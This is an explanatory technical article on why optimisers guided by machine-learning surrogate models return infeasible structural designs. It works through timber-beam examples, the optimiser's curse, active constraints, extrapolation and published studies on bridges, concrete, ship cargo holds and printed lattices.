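# Infeasible structural designs from machine-learning surrogate models: causes, prevention and detection

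## What is a surrogate model, and when is a structural design feasible?

In structural engineering, a surrogate model is a learned function that predicts the result of a slow simulation or physical test. An engineer trains it on examples, such as a few hundred bridge decks whose stresses have already been computed, and then applies it to decks that nobody has analysed. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, so an optimiser (an algorithm that searches for the best predicted design) can compare thousands of candidates and return the lightest or the cheapest. Sometimes the optimiser returns an infeasible design, meaning one that cannot stand, cannot be built, or breaks the building code.

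### Why engineers replace the simulation

*Machine Learning in Structural Design* (Málaga-Chuquitaype, 2022) defines structural design as choosing the number, layout, shape and size of a structure's parts to reach some objective, usually low cost, within limits on resistance and serviceability. Searching for a design is so tedious that engineers mostly settle for the first one that meets every hard requirement, even though better ones exist.

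Much of the tedium comes from finite element analysis, a simulation that divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them. Engineers have to rerun it whenever they change the design, such as by moving a pier or thinning a slab. Achhab, Jehel and Gatuingt (2025), in *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases*, ran 10,000 simulations to map which pier positions keep one fairly simple bridge deck within its deflection limit. A surrogate trained on 24 well-chosen simulations estimated the share of failing layouts with an error of 0.68% relative to the full set. Laboratory work is slower still, because concrete has to cure for days or weeks before anyone can crush it to measure its strength.

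The training examples usually come from the same slow solver that the surrogate is meant to replace, so the solver has to be run many times before the surrogate can save any time. *Discrete energy as an exact label-free training objective for finite-element surrogates* (2026) describes this dependence as circular and identifies the supply of solved examples, rather than the design of the network, as the main bottleneck. Sharing data would help, but design firms rarely publish theirs, as Bleker, Güneş and D'Acunto (2025) point out in *BridgeNet*, and most research teams generate their own.

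The time a learned model saves also depends on which steps are counted. *OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 51,800 GPU hours to produce half a million optimised structures. Its trained model proposes a new structure in 1.2 seconds, about 45 times faster than the 55 seconds conventional optimisation takes on the same hardware. The proposal needs ten further rounds of conventional optimisation to come within 5% of the conventional result, which reduces the speed-up to a factor of 3.65.

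### The workflow on a concrete rail bridge

A second bridge study by the same French team, *Accelerating the Serviceability-Based Design of Reinforced Concrete Rail Bridges under Geometric Uncertainties* (Achhab, Jehel and Gatuingt, 2025), shows the usual steps. The team modelled a four-span deck, 40 m long and 8 m wide. Builders sometimes discover an obstruction underground and have to move a pier, and the team wanted to know beforehand which changes the deck would tolerate. The design variables, the quantities a designer or optimiser may change, were the positions of the three inner piers, each within a 10 m range, and the thickness of the deck, from 30 to 60 cm.

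They first sampled designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal slices and takes one value from each, so a modest number of samples covers the whole range. A model's training distribution is the range and mixture of designs it learns from. A deck 70 cm thick would lie outside the training distribution here.

A finite element program then computed the highest tensile stress in the steel bars for each sample, which directly affects how wide the cracks in the concrete become. The team fitted several kinds of surrogate to the results of between 50 and 300 simulations. The most successful was Kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression, which predicts the stress in a new design from the results for similar designs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

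For scoring, the team had held back 50 simulations that no model saw in training. The headline score was R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a simulated stress, ŷᵢ the prediction for the same deck and ȳ the average of the simulated stresses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The best Kriging model came close to 0.99 with 150 training simulations and exceeded it with 200. Even a model this accurate can mislead an optimiser. Achhab and colleagues used the surrogate to sort decks into safe and failing, and left out the last step of the workflow, in which an optimiser searches for the best design.

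### Design as an optimisation problem

To search, the engineer has to state the problem in a form that an algorithm can work on. Let x stand for the list of design variables and c(x) for the cost, weight or emissions of the design. The problem is then:

minimise c(x) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, for j = 1, …, m

Each gⱼ is a constraint, a condition that the design must meet, written so that zero is the limit. If the steel stress is q(x) and the permitted stress is L, then g(x) = q(x) − L. A constraint is active if the chosen design is exactly at its limit, where g(x) = 0. A design is feasible if it meets every constraint under the true physics and the actual code rules.

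Røstum, Morlier and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder*, carried out such a search for a three-span concrete road bridge, 70 m long, with fifteen design variables and nine constraints. They began with 30 simulations and fitted Kriging-type surrogates to the costs and the constraints. In each of 50 further rounds, the algorithm looked for a candidate with a high value of expected saving multiplied by the probability of meeting every constraint. The team then simulated that candidate and refitted the surrogates. The final designs cost 10% to 15% less than a conventional design and caused about 20% less emissions. The girder's depth fell from 1.5 m to about 1.0 to 1.1 m.

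During the search, an optimiser of this kind uses predicted constraints ĝⱼ(x) in place of the true gⱼ(x). It can therefore accept an infeasible design if the surrogate predicts ĝⱼ below zero where the true gⱼ is above zero. It can also accept one if somebody left out the constraint that the design violates. Simulating each candidate, as Røstum and colleagues did, guards against the first error but not the second.

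### Impossible or unbuildable geometry

Some designs are infeasible because their material is disconnected, a fault that can be found without calculating any stresses. Topology optimisation, the method that Chen and colleagues set out to speed up, decides where in a given space to put material and where to leave holes. Their model is generative, meaning it outputs a whole design, whereas an ordinary surrogate only predicts how a given design will perform. Such models often learn to match known layouts pixel by pixel, and a layout can match nearly everywhere but still have a gap in the one strut that carries the load to the ground. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) warns that such designs can look plausible but contain floating material that carries no load.

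Chen and colleagues measured how often the loaded parts of a structure were not connected to its supports. They used the 312 test problems that allowed the least material, 5% to 10% of the available volume. In 41% of the structures from the largest version of NITO-3D, an older model they had retrained on their own data, less than 1% of the applied force acted on supported material. The same was true of about 1% of OAT3D's structures. Connection is only a minimum requirement, however, and OAT3D still failed about 72% of these problems, mostly with structures that were connected to their supports but more than twice as flexible as the reference design.

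A concrete recipe can also be physically impossible. It lists the kilograms of each ingredient in one cubic metre, so the volumes of the ingredients, plus a little trapped air, must add up to one cubic metre. In *Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks*, Nugraha, Im and Lee (2025) trained a network to complete partly specified recipes, guided by a surrogate for compressive strength. Before correction, the network gave 8% to 10% of the 149 test recipes impossible shares of slag and fly ash, the industrial by-products that replace some of the cement, and some of these shares were negative. The team fixed this by clipping every ingredient to the range found in the training data, but left the volume balance to future work.

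One of their published recipes shows why that matters. It contains 540 kg of cement, 146 kg of water and 1,572 kg of stone and sand. At typical densities (3,150 kg/m³ for cement, 2,650 kg/m³ for stone and sand), these fill only about 0.91 m³ of the intended cubic metre. Air would have to fill the remaining 9%, but ordinary concrete traps perhaps 2%. A plant could mix the ingredients, but it would get about 0.93 m³ of concrete, with some 580 kg of cement per cubic metre. The clipping step had capped cement at 540 kg, the highest value in the training data, so the real mix would lie outside the range that the step was meant to enforce. A simple remedy is to include the total volume among the constraints on the search, as *An Extended Multi-Model Regression Approach for Compressive Strength Prediction and Optimization* (2021) does.

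A design can also be geometrically possible but unbuildable. An optimiser that treats steel area as a continuous quantity may select bar sizes that no supplier makes, and Røstum and colleagues note that their reinforcement and tendon amounts would have to be adjusted to available sizes.

### Broken mechanics

A design may have a buildable shape but predicted internal forces that no structure at rest could have. Purely data-driven models do not encode laws such as the conservation of momentum (Pan, Mason and Matar, 2021, *Data-Centric Engineering*), so their training does not require the forces they predict to balance.

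Bleker, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Text2Structure3D*, built a model that turns a written description into a bridge of pin-jointed bars, and gives both the position of every joint and the force in every bar. For the bridge to stand still, the forces at each free joint i have to cancel:

rᵢ = pᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) = 0

In this equation, pᵢ is the load on the joint, xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of the joint and its neighbours, and qᵢⱼ is the force in the connecting bar divided by the bar's length. The residual force, rᵢ, is what is left over, and a joint with a nonzero residual force would start to move.

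The raw output does not satisfy this equation, because the model makes small, separate errors in the positions and the forces. The team therefore added a correction step that adjusts both until the residuals are close to zero. Over 1,000 generated bridges, the joints were on average 5.88 m from where the predicted forces required them to be, with a very wide scatter. After correction, the average gap was 0.40 m. The model considers only one load case and no material properties, so even a bridge in perfect equilibrium may have bars far too thin for the forces in them.

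### A broken code rule

Building codes organise most of their requirements around limit states, conditions beyond which a structure no longer performs as required. Ultimate limit states concern collapse, for instance through bending or shear. Serviceability limit states concern problems in ordinary use, including sagging, cracking and vibration. Codes also set detailing rules, such as a minimum spacing between steel bars so that wet concrete can flow around them, and a minimum amount of steel so that a beam does not fail suddenly when its concrete first cracks.

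A physically possible design can still break a limit that it has to meet. In the 10,000-simulation study by Achhab and colleagues, 6.7% of the pier layouts let the deck sag by more than the allowed 1/400 of the first span, though such a deck may be in no danger of collapse.

A feasibility check can easily omit a design rule, as happened in the girder study by Røstum and colleagues. Their final designs met all nine constraints in the finite element model, but these did not include minimum reinforcement, and the team acknowledge that the designs may not comply with it. They expect small adjustments to fix this with little effect on cost, which is plausible because a shallower girder also needs less minimum steel. But the conventional design used for comparison did follow the rule, so some of the reported saving may come from leaving it out. It is safest to call the girder feasible with respect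 to the nine constraints checked, and to name them.

### A timber beam with a known answer

A glued-timber beam, simple enough to solve by hand, illustrates these definitions. It rests on two supports L = 6 m apart and carries a uniform load w = 10 kN/m, including its own weight. Its width b is 140 mm. The timber has a stiffness E of 12 GPa and a bending strength of 15 MPa, and the beam may sag by no more than span/300, which is 20 mm. The only design variable is the depth d, and the aim is to minimise the volume of timber, so the best beam is the shallowest one that passes both the strength and sag checks.

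These figures are assumed for the example. A real design code would apply different loads to the two checks and reduce the strength by a resistance factor. The example uses one load for both checks and ignores shear, sideways buckling and the slow creep of timber.

Take strength first. The bending moment at midspan is M = wL²/8 = 45 kN·m, and the largest stress is 6M/(bd²). Setting this equal to 15 MPa gives

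d = √(6 × 45,000,000 / (140 × 15)) ≈ 359 mm

The deflection at midspan is 5wL⁴/(384EI), with I = bd³/12. Setting it equal to 20 mm gives

d³ = 5wL⁴ / (32 × E × b × 20) ≈ 60,270,000 mm³, so d ≈ 392 mm

In the standard form, the two constraints are g₁(d) = (359/d)² − 1 ≤ 0 for strength and g₂(d) = (392/d)³ − 1 ≤ 0 for deflection. The beam has to satisfy both, so the optimum is about 392 mm. Deflection is the active constraint at this value, and the timber is at about 84% of its strength limit.

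| Depth (mm) | Bending stress (limit 15 MPa) | Deflection (limit 20 mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 16.7 | 30.7 | fails both checks |
| 359 | 15.0 | 26.1 | passes strength only |
| 380 | 13.4 | 22.0 | passes strength only |
| 392.1 | 12.5 | 20.0 | optimum |
| 400 | 12.1 | 18.8 | feasible, slightly heavy |

The 380 mm beam is easy to make, its forces balance and it is strong enough for its load, but it sags 2 mm more than the limit allows. It uses 3% less timber than the true optimum, so an optimiser will rank it above that optimum whenever the surrogate underestimates the sag by enough to make the beam appear feasible.

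## Why can an accurate model lead to a design that fails?

Suppose a surrogate predicts the sag of the 6 m timber beam, and every prediction is 8% too low. The optimiser then looks for the shallowest beam at which 0.92 times the true sag is within the 20 mm limit. Sag falls with the cube of the depth, so the answer is

d = 392.1 × 0.92^(1/3) ≈ 381.3 mm

In whole millimetres, the optimiser returns 382 mm. The surrogate predicts a sag of 19.9 mm for this beam, but the true sag is about 21.6 mm, so the beam fails.

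A constant error like this is easy to follow by hand. Real surrogates predict too high for some designs and too low for others, and these errors can lead to an infeasible design in several ways. An optimiser can return an infeasible design even when the surrogate makes no errors.

### A good average and one bad prediction

When tested on beams with depths spread evenly from 300 to 600 mm, the faulty beam surrogate has an R² of about 0.98, even though it errs on the unsafe side every time. The R² is high because the errors are small compared with the spread in the beams' true sag, which ranges from about 6 to 45 mm. On beams between 370 and 420 mm deep, the range that matters for this design, its R² is only 0.46.

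Rearranging the definition of R² gives the typical size of the errors:

root-mean-square error = σ × √(1 − R²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values in the test set. An R² of 0.99 therefore means a typical error of 10% of σ. For the beams between 300 and 600 mm deep, σ is about 10 mm, so even a surrogate with that R² would typically be wrong by about 1 mm.

Individual errors can be far larger. A surrogate that is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 test beams and wrong by 3σ (31 mm) on the other still has an R² of 0.991. The optimiser relies on the prediction for the one design it returns, and R² does not limit the error in that prediction.

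A bound on the error at every design would give a real guarantee. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (2026) shows that if the predicted objective is never wrong by more than ε, the design with the best predicted objective is at most 2ε worse than the true optimum, because the prediction may be ε too good for that design and ε too poor for the optimum. Similarly, if a predicted constraint is never wrong by more than ε, an accepted design can exceed the limit by at most ε.

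### The search selects flattering errors

An optimiser can select a design because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates how good it is, and usually both contribute.

Let s(x) = c(x) − ĉ(x) be the true cost of a design minus its predicted cost, so that a positive s means the design costs more than predicted. Assume that s averages zero for any design picked in advance. Let x* be the design with the lowest true cost and x̂ the design with the lowest predicted cost. Then

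s(x̂) = c(x̂) − ĉ(x̂) ≥ c(x*) − ĉ(x̂) ≥ c(x*) − ĉ(x*) = s(x*)

The inequalities hold because no design truly costs less than x*, and no design has a lower predicted cost than x̂. Since s(x*) averages zero, s(x̂) averages at least zero. It averages more than zero if prediction errors sometimes lead to the choice of a design that truly costs more than x*. The chosen design then costs more than predicted on average, even though the surrogate is unbiased at every design.

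Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same kind of bias for decisions fitted to data and relates it to overfitting.

The effect can be large. Suppose three bridge decks have the same true cost, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of €10,000. The deck that looks cheapest will cost on average €8,500 more than predicted. With ten decks, the gap is €15,400. Both gaps are based on figures from Smith and Winkler, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

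The gap shrinks if one option is clearly better than the rest, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixed a simulation error in those results. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it revised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

Correlation between errors also reduces the effect. A surrogate that overrates a 390 mm beam probably overrates a 391 mm beam too, so an optimiser that compares 10,000 designs has fewer than 10,000 independent chances to find one that looks better than it is. But an error that all designs share, like the 8% in the beam example, is just as large whichever design the optimiser selects.

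Smith and Winkler show that, in theory, the bias disappears if the analyst combines each estimate with a correct prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. Kriging does something similar, so choosing its lowest prediction introduces no bias if its assumptions about how the cost varies between designs are exactly right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the right probabilities. Kriging software usually estimates them from the same few hundred simulations.

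An optimiser tends to select designs for which the surrogate's predictions are too favourable, and this applies to the constraints as well as the objective. Suppose ten lightweight designs all break a limit by one standard deviation of the surrogate's error. Each has a 16% chance of appearing feasible. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten appears feasible is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%. The optimiser will then choose that infeasible design over any heavier one that meets the limit.

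### The best design is usually at a limit

The lightest design normally has at least one active constraint, because if every constraint had slack, the optimiser could remove more material. Deb, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability-Based Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, note that an optimum usually lies on the boundary of one constraint or where several boundaries meet. Small deviations in the built dimensions will therefore often make the design infeasible. An error in the surrogate can also make it infeasible, even if it is built exactly as drawn.

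*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the residual s(x) = g(x) − ĝ(x), the true constraint value minus the predicted one. At an active constraint the optimiser has pushed the prediction to its limit, so ĝ(x̂) = 0 and therefore

g(x̂) = s(x̂)

The design is infeasible if s(x̂) is positive. If the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of that is one half. With m active constraints and independent errors, the design is feasible only if all m errors are on the safe side, so

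P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1/2)^m

This is 75% for two active constraints and 31/32, or about 97%, for five.

This formula does not include the surrogate's accuracy. A more accurate surrogate makes the violation smaller, but no less likely. Even an ideal Kriging model, which is not subject to the optimiser's curse, gives a 50% chance of violation at a single active constraint. A small violation seldom makes a structure collapse, because codes include safety margins, but the design is still infeasible.

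The formula depends on three assumptions, and real problems often depart from them:

- **The errors at the chosen design are equally likely to be safe or unsafe.** Selection tends to make unsafe errors more likely, so the true chance can be higher than the formula gives.
- **All m constraints are active.** The timber beam has two constraints, but only deflection is active at the optimum. In general, a design has no more active constraints than design variables, so five active constraints require at least five variables.
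- **The errors are independent.** One surrogate trained on one set of simulations may well be too optimistic about several constraints at once. If the errors are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a violation with five active constraints is 5/6, or 83%. If all the errors always have the same sign, it is back to 50%.

Even a little slack greatly reduces the chance of violating a constraint. Engineers measure slack with the reliability index, which Duke University's *Uncertainty, Design, and Optimization* (2026) defines as the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and the limit. An active constraint has an index of zero with respect to surrogate error, which means a 50% chance of violation if the errors are normally distributed. An index of 1 reduces that chance to 16%, and an index of 2 reduces it to about 2%.

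Rounding up to available sizes can provide this slack by accident. If a supplier sells the timber beam only in steps of 40 mm, the engineer has to replace the 382 mm beam with a 400 mm one, which sags 18.8 mm and passes. The next size down, 360 mm, would appear feasible only if the surrogate underestimated its sag by about 23% or more.

### Searching where there is no data

A surrogate's test score indicates its accuracy on designs like those in its training distribution. An optimiser can move outside that distribution unless a constraint keeps it there.

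The risk is easiest to see in inverse design, where the engineer specifies a response and the algorithm searches for a design that produces it. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, split the true mismatch into parts. Let F(a) be the true response of design a, F̂(a) the predicted response, u* the target and Δ(a) = F(a) − F̂(a) the surrogate's error. Then

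‖F(a) − u*‖² = ‖F̂(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨F̂(a) − u*, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

The optimiser can evaluate only the first term on the right, the predicted mismatch. If it reduces that term to zero, the middle term also becomes zero, leaving ‖Δ(a)‖². The design then misses its target by exactly the surrogate's error, which can be large if the design is unlike anything in the training data.

The team tested this on the flow of fluid through porous material. They trained a neural network on 6,000 simulated examples and searched for material properties that would produce a given pressure field. The search missed the target by 88% when it followed the network's gradients from a random guess. The error was 13% when the search started from a realistic guess, and 2.3% when the team restricted it to properties that resembled the training data. How much harm the search does depends heavily on the problem. In an easier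 version, where the material could take only two values, the random start led to an error of only 5%.

In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) trained a network to predict an engine's torque and emissions of nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide from the fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio. The data came from 64 simulated trips of 25 minutes each. An optimiser then searched for the engine and driving pattern that would pollute least while delivering the torque needed for a given trip.

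The optimiser's best solution was an engine with negative emissions. The team had limited each input to the range found in the training data, but the optimiser chose combinations of fuel and engine speed that did not occur there. Requiring emissions to be at least zero would only have hidden the problem, since the optimiser could then have returned an engine with no emissions. The team instead kept the search inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. The results were sensible, although this restriction may exclude the true optimum.

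Separate limits on each variable become less useful as the number of variables grows. The girder study by Røstum and colleagues had fifteen variables. If each can take any value in its range, about 79% of the possible combinations (1 − 0.9¹⁵) have at least one variable in the outermost 5% at either end of its range. A few hundred samples cannot cover so many edges and corners, and optimisers often end up there. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), the electronic power module designs chosen for the lowest stress in the ceramic layer were at the edges of the design space, and their predicted stresses were about a quarter too low.

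Pan and colleagues warn that surrogates can also introduce false local minima, which are dips in the predicted objective that do not exist in the true one. An optimiser can settle in one of these dips. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), who design components for radio chips, call the overall result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts that the design meets its target almost perfectly, but a full simulation shows that it is far off, even though the surrogate did well on held-out data.

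### Rules missing from the data or the problem

Some infeasible designs would appear even if every prediction were exact. Suppose the optimiser may now choose the width of the timber beam as well as its depth, up to a depth of 1.2 m. For the same amount of timber, a deeper, narrower beam is stronger in bending and stiffer, so the lightest beam that passes the strength and deflection checks is 1,200 mm deep and 12.5 mm thick. Its bending stress is exactly 15 MPa, it sags only 8 mm, and it uses 73% less timber than the original optimum. However, it would buckle sideways under the load, and neither check covers buckling.

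A surrogate trained on bending stresses and deflections cannot learn about sideways buckling, because neither quantity depends on it. The engineer has to add a buckling check to the problem. The same applies to code rules, such as the minimum reinforcement requirement that Røstum and colleagues left out.

A rule can also be missing because the training data leave out failures. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used optimisers to design aircraft wings with a learned aerodynamic model trained only on simulations that ran to completion. The model often predicted excellent performance for wings whose simulations then failed because the program could not divide the space around the wing into a usable mesh or reach a stable solution. A failed simulation leaves the engineer with no evidence that the wing works, though it does not prove that the wing is physically impossible.

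A second model can be trained to predict which simulations will fail, but it can lose accuracy under optimisation just as a performance model can. WingBench tested several such models and measured their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on held-out records, but between 0.41 and 0.75 on wings that optimisers had proposed, so some did worse than guessing on the designs they were needed for.

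Structural data may have similar gaps. A database of concrete strengths contains only mixes that somebody managed to cast and test. A mix too stiff to place may never be recorded, so a model trained on the database may have no examples of that failure.

### A training loss that ignores direction

Most surrogates learn by minimising the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Squaring the error removes its sign, so predicting 2 mm too much sag counts the same as predicting 2 mm too little. But a surrogate that overestimates sag by 8% leads to a depth of 403 mm, which is safe and uses about 3% more timber than necessary, while one that underestimates it by 8% leads to the 382 mm beam, which fails.

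Picheny, Kim and colleagues (2008), in *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling*, point out that most surrogates are built to be unbiased, so a prediction has a 50% chance of being above the true value. For a quantity such as the maximum stress in a part, an engineer would prefer predictions that are usually too high. They tested several ways to shift predictions upward, including safety margins and fits that stay above the training data. All of these make the surrogate less accurate on average, so an engineer who chooses a model by R² alone will tend to reject the safer one.

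Squared error causes a different problem in models that propose designs directly. For a given target, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the designs in the data that meet the target, and the average of good designs can be a bad one. Suppose a bridge over a road can have its pier on either side. A model trained on equal numbers of each design will put the pier in the middle of the road. Song and colleagues describe the same fault in chip components, where averaging can produce a coil that cannot be made because it has a fractional number of turns.

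### Does more data solve the problem?

A common reply is that these are the faults of a poor surrogate, and that enough data would remove them. This is partly right. More data usually reduces the size of the errors, which weakens the selection effect and makes violations smaller. For the timber beam, the improvement looks like this:

| Surrogate underestimates sag by | Depth chosen (mm) | True sag (limit 20 mm) |
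|---|---|---|
| 8% | 382 | 21.6 |
| 4% | 387 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 391 | 20.2 |

All three beams fail, but few engineers would worry about 0.2 mm of extra sag, and a small margin would cover it. For an active constraint, more data can therefore solve the practical problem by making violations smaller, even though they remain just as likely. But if errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, as they often do with noisy measurements, cutting the error from 8% to 1% takes 64 times as many examples.

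The extra data also has to be accurate. If the 8% error comes from the solver, for example because its mesh is too coarse, more simulations with the same mesh will only reproduce it. In the power-module study, changing the mesh shifted the computed ceramic stress by between −16% and +15% at some designs, so some of the apparent surrogate error may have come from the solver.

For errors outside the training distribution, the source of new data matters more than the amount. In the power-module study, the team simulated the designs the optimiser had chosen, added the results to the training data and searched again. Two rounds removed most of the error at the designs with the best compromise between objectives. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer likewise conclude that finding the true optimum requires alternating between searching the surrogate and running new simulations.

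Even a large dataset may not cover all the designs that an optimiser tries. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) used a million simulations of laser pulses for nuclear fusion, and its main surrogate had an average error of 1.4%. Optimising a 12-number description of each pulse directly on a surrogate still often produced pulses unlike the training data, for which the predictions were unreliable. The resulting pulses missed their targets by 10%, compared with about 2% for a model that generated whole pulses. The team attributes that gap to the detail lost in the 12-number description, so it does not measure the effect of extrapolation alone.

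More data can make a surrogate's errors smaller, but a surrogate trained on squared error remains as likely to err on the unsafe side as on the safe side. More data of the same kind also does not supply a missing rule. With a million more simulations of bending stress and sag, the surrogate would predict the behaviour of the 12.5 mm plank more precisely, but the optimiser would still choose that plank.

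## How often do surrogate-guided designs break their constraints?

Researchers measure this by checking designs that a learned model helped to produce against the actual rules or with a physics solver. Reported failure rates range from a few per cent to 100%. Much of that spread arises because the studies tested different things and defined failure differently.

### Twenty-five rules for a ship's cargo hold

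The most detailed count comes from ship design, where private bodies called classification societies certify ships and publish structural rules for them. *MiDShip* (Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues, 2026) turned 22 clauses from the rules of one society, the American Bureau of Shipping, into 25 constraints on the cargo holds of tankers, containerships and bulk carriers. Most set a minimum thickness, depth or bending strength for a steel part. Each hold has 120 parameters, including plate thicknesses and the size and number of the stiffeners, the ribs that reinforce the plates.

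The team first generated 6,020 holds at random. None met all 25 constraints, so feasible holds probably make up less than 0.05% of what the random generator produces. The average hold broke 13 constraints.

The team then trained a neural network on 4,816 of these holds to predict how far each one is from each limit. On the 1,204 holds kept back for testing, R² ranged from 0.712 to 0.985, depending on the constraint. These scores apply to transformed values, however. If d is the shortfall on a constraint (positive for a violation) and d_min is the most negative value in the training data, meaning the largest slack, then the network predicts

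d̃ = 2 / (1 + exp(5d/d_min)) − 1

The transformation keeps the limit at zero but compresses large violations towards 1 and large slack towards −1. An R² on this scale does not measure the error in millimetres or how often the network wrongly predicts whether a hold meets a limit.

The search for better holds started from the 25 random ones that came closest to passing, each of which broke between one and three constraints. It blended these seeds and adjusted each blend in 100 steps, using the network's gradients to reduce the total penalty

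Σⱼ max(0, d̃ⱼ + 0.7)

The 0.7 builds in a margin, since a constraint adds to the penalty until its predicted slack reaches about 35% of the largest slack in the training data. The search also slightly favored light, strong structures and added a little random noise so that the results would differ.

Of 500 candidates, 496 produced a valid 3D geometry, and the team checked these with the rule equations. Of those 496 holds, 322 (64.9%) satisfied all 25 constraints, 145 broke one and 29 broke two.

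That makes 203 violations in 12,400 individual checks, a pass rate of 98.4% per check. If violations were independent, a design would have about a 66% chance of passing all 25 checks, which is close to the observed figure. A design method can therefore pass nearly all individual checks while about a third of its designs break at least one constraint.

The 35% failure rate describes the whole procedure, and errors in the network may not explain all of the failures. The search treats every parameter as continuous and then rounds quantities such as the number of girders to the nearest whole number, which can use up the slack in a constraint. It also stops after 100 steps, so some candidates may not have reached the margin even in the network's predictions.

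The test was easier than a real design task in several ways. The seeds were already close to feasible, and the results stayed close together, with an average nearest-neighbour distance less than a third of that among random holds. The search also put little weight on saving steel. A search for the lightest hold would push designs closer to more of the limits, and with the same network it would probably break them more often unless it kept a similar margin.

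The 25 constraints also leave out buckling, fatigue and the loads on the ship as a whole. Adding those checks could lower the pass rate but not raise it, because a hold must meet every constraint to be feasible. The American Bureau of Shipping funded the work but has not reviewed the team's version of its rules.

### Repair with the rule equations

The same team tried a method that needs no surrogate. For each broken constraint, a repair program uses the rule equation to calculate how much larger or more closely spaced the steel parts should be. It then adds a random margin of 10% to 35% for thicknesses and depths, 20% to 30% for spacing, and 35% to 60% for section modulus, the cross-section property that determines bending stress. The team used a language model to help work out which parameters affect which constraint, but the finished program follows fixed rules.

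Bagazinski and colleagues started with 3,127 random holds, which broke about ten constraints each, and used the method to make two repaired versions of each hold. Of the 6,237 versions with a valid geometry, 4,952 (79.4%) met all 25 constraints.

The program uses the exact equations but did not succeed every time, partly because the software that draws the hold moves some stiffeners after the repair to line them up with neighbouring parts. This changes their spacing, and a bulkhead (a wall across the hold) has to be thicker if its stiffeners are further apart. In 505 repaired holds, the bulkhead ended up too thin. The most common failure, in 745 holds, was a stiffener on the hopper plates, at the corners of the hold, that was too weak in bending. The rules for these stiffeners differ between containerships and bulk carriers, and the program did not fully account for that.

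About a fifth of the repaired holds therefore failed without any surrogate error. The 79.4% cannot be compared directly with the 64.9% for the surrogate-guided search, because the repairs started from much worse holds, used different margins and could add steel without regard to weight.

### Does a more accurate surrogate choose better designs?

The ship study tested one network, so it cannot show whether a more accurate one would have produced better holds. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates*, compared several networks on one task, designing 3D-printed plastic lattices that absorb an impact. A lattice is feasible if a 6 kg weight dropped from half a metre crushes it by at least 40 mm without the force exceeding 3,500 N. They checked each lattice against these limits using a simple mechanical model fixed in advance.

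For each of five plastics, the researchers trained three networks to predict how the force changes as the lattice is crushed. The first learned from the data alone, the second had an extra training penalty for errors in the absorbed energy, and the third had that penalty plus other physical ones. They tested each network on 25,000 new lattices and measured the error in the force curve, the share of lattices predicted to be feasible that actually failed, and how many of the network's ten lightest choices were feasible.

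| Plastic | Network | Curve error | Predicted feasible but failed | Feasible among top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-fibre nylon | data only | 0.260 | 40% | 2 |
| Carbon-fibre nylon | energy penalty | 0.402 | 0% | 10 |
| PLA | energy penalty | 0.119 | 0% | 2 |
| PLA | data only | 0.462 | 0% | 5 |
| PETG | energy penalty | 0.405 | 0% | 10 |
| PETG | all penalties | 0.408 | 0% | 7 |
| PETG | data only | 0.408 | 0% | 0 |

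The curve error here is the root-mean-square error divided by the range of forces. For carbon-fibre nylon, the network with the smallest curve error made the least safe choices. For PETG, three networks with almost the same curve error found ten, seven and no feasible lattices. The most accurate network did make the best choices for PETG and a fourth plastic, plain nylon, but nobody could have known from the curve errors alone which materials would behave this way.

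The safer network is sometimes less useful. With carbon-fibre nylon, the data-only network's top ten included the lightest feasible lattice of all 25,000, while the safer network's best choice was 6.9 g heavier. An engineer who can test all ten lattices would do better with the data-only network, but one who has to build the first suggestion untested would do better with the safer network.

A network can also have a failure rate of zero because it classes almost nothing as feasible. This apparently happened with the data-only network for PETG, which made no false predictions of feasibility but also found no feasible lattices. In a separate test of different penalty weights, one version made no false predictions of feasibility, but on average it classed fewer than one lattice in a thousand as feasible.

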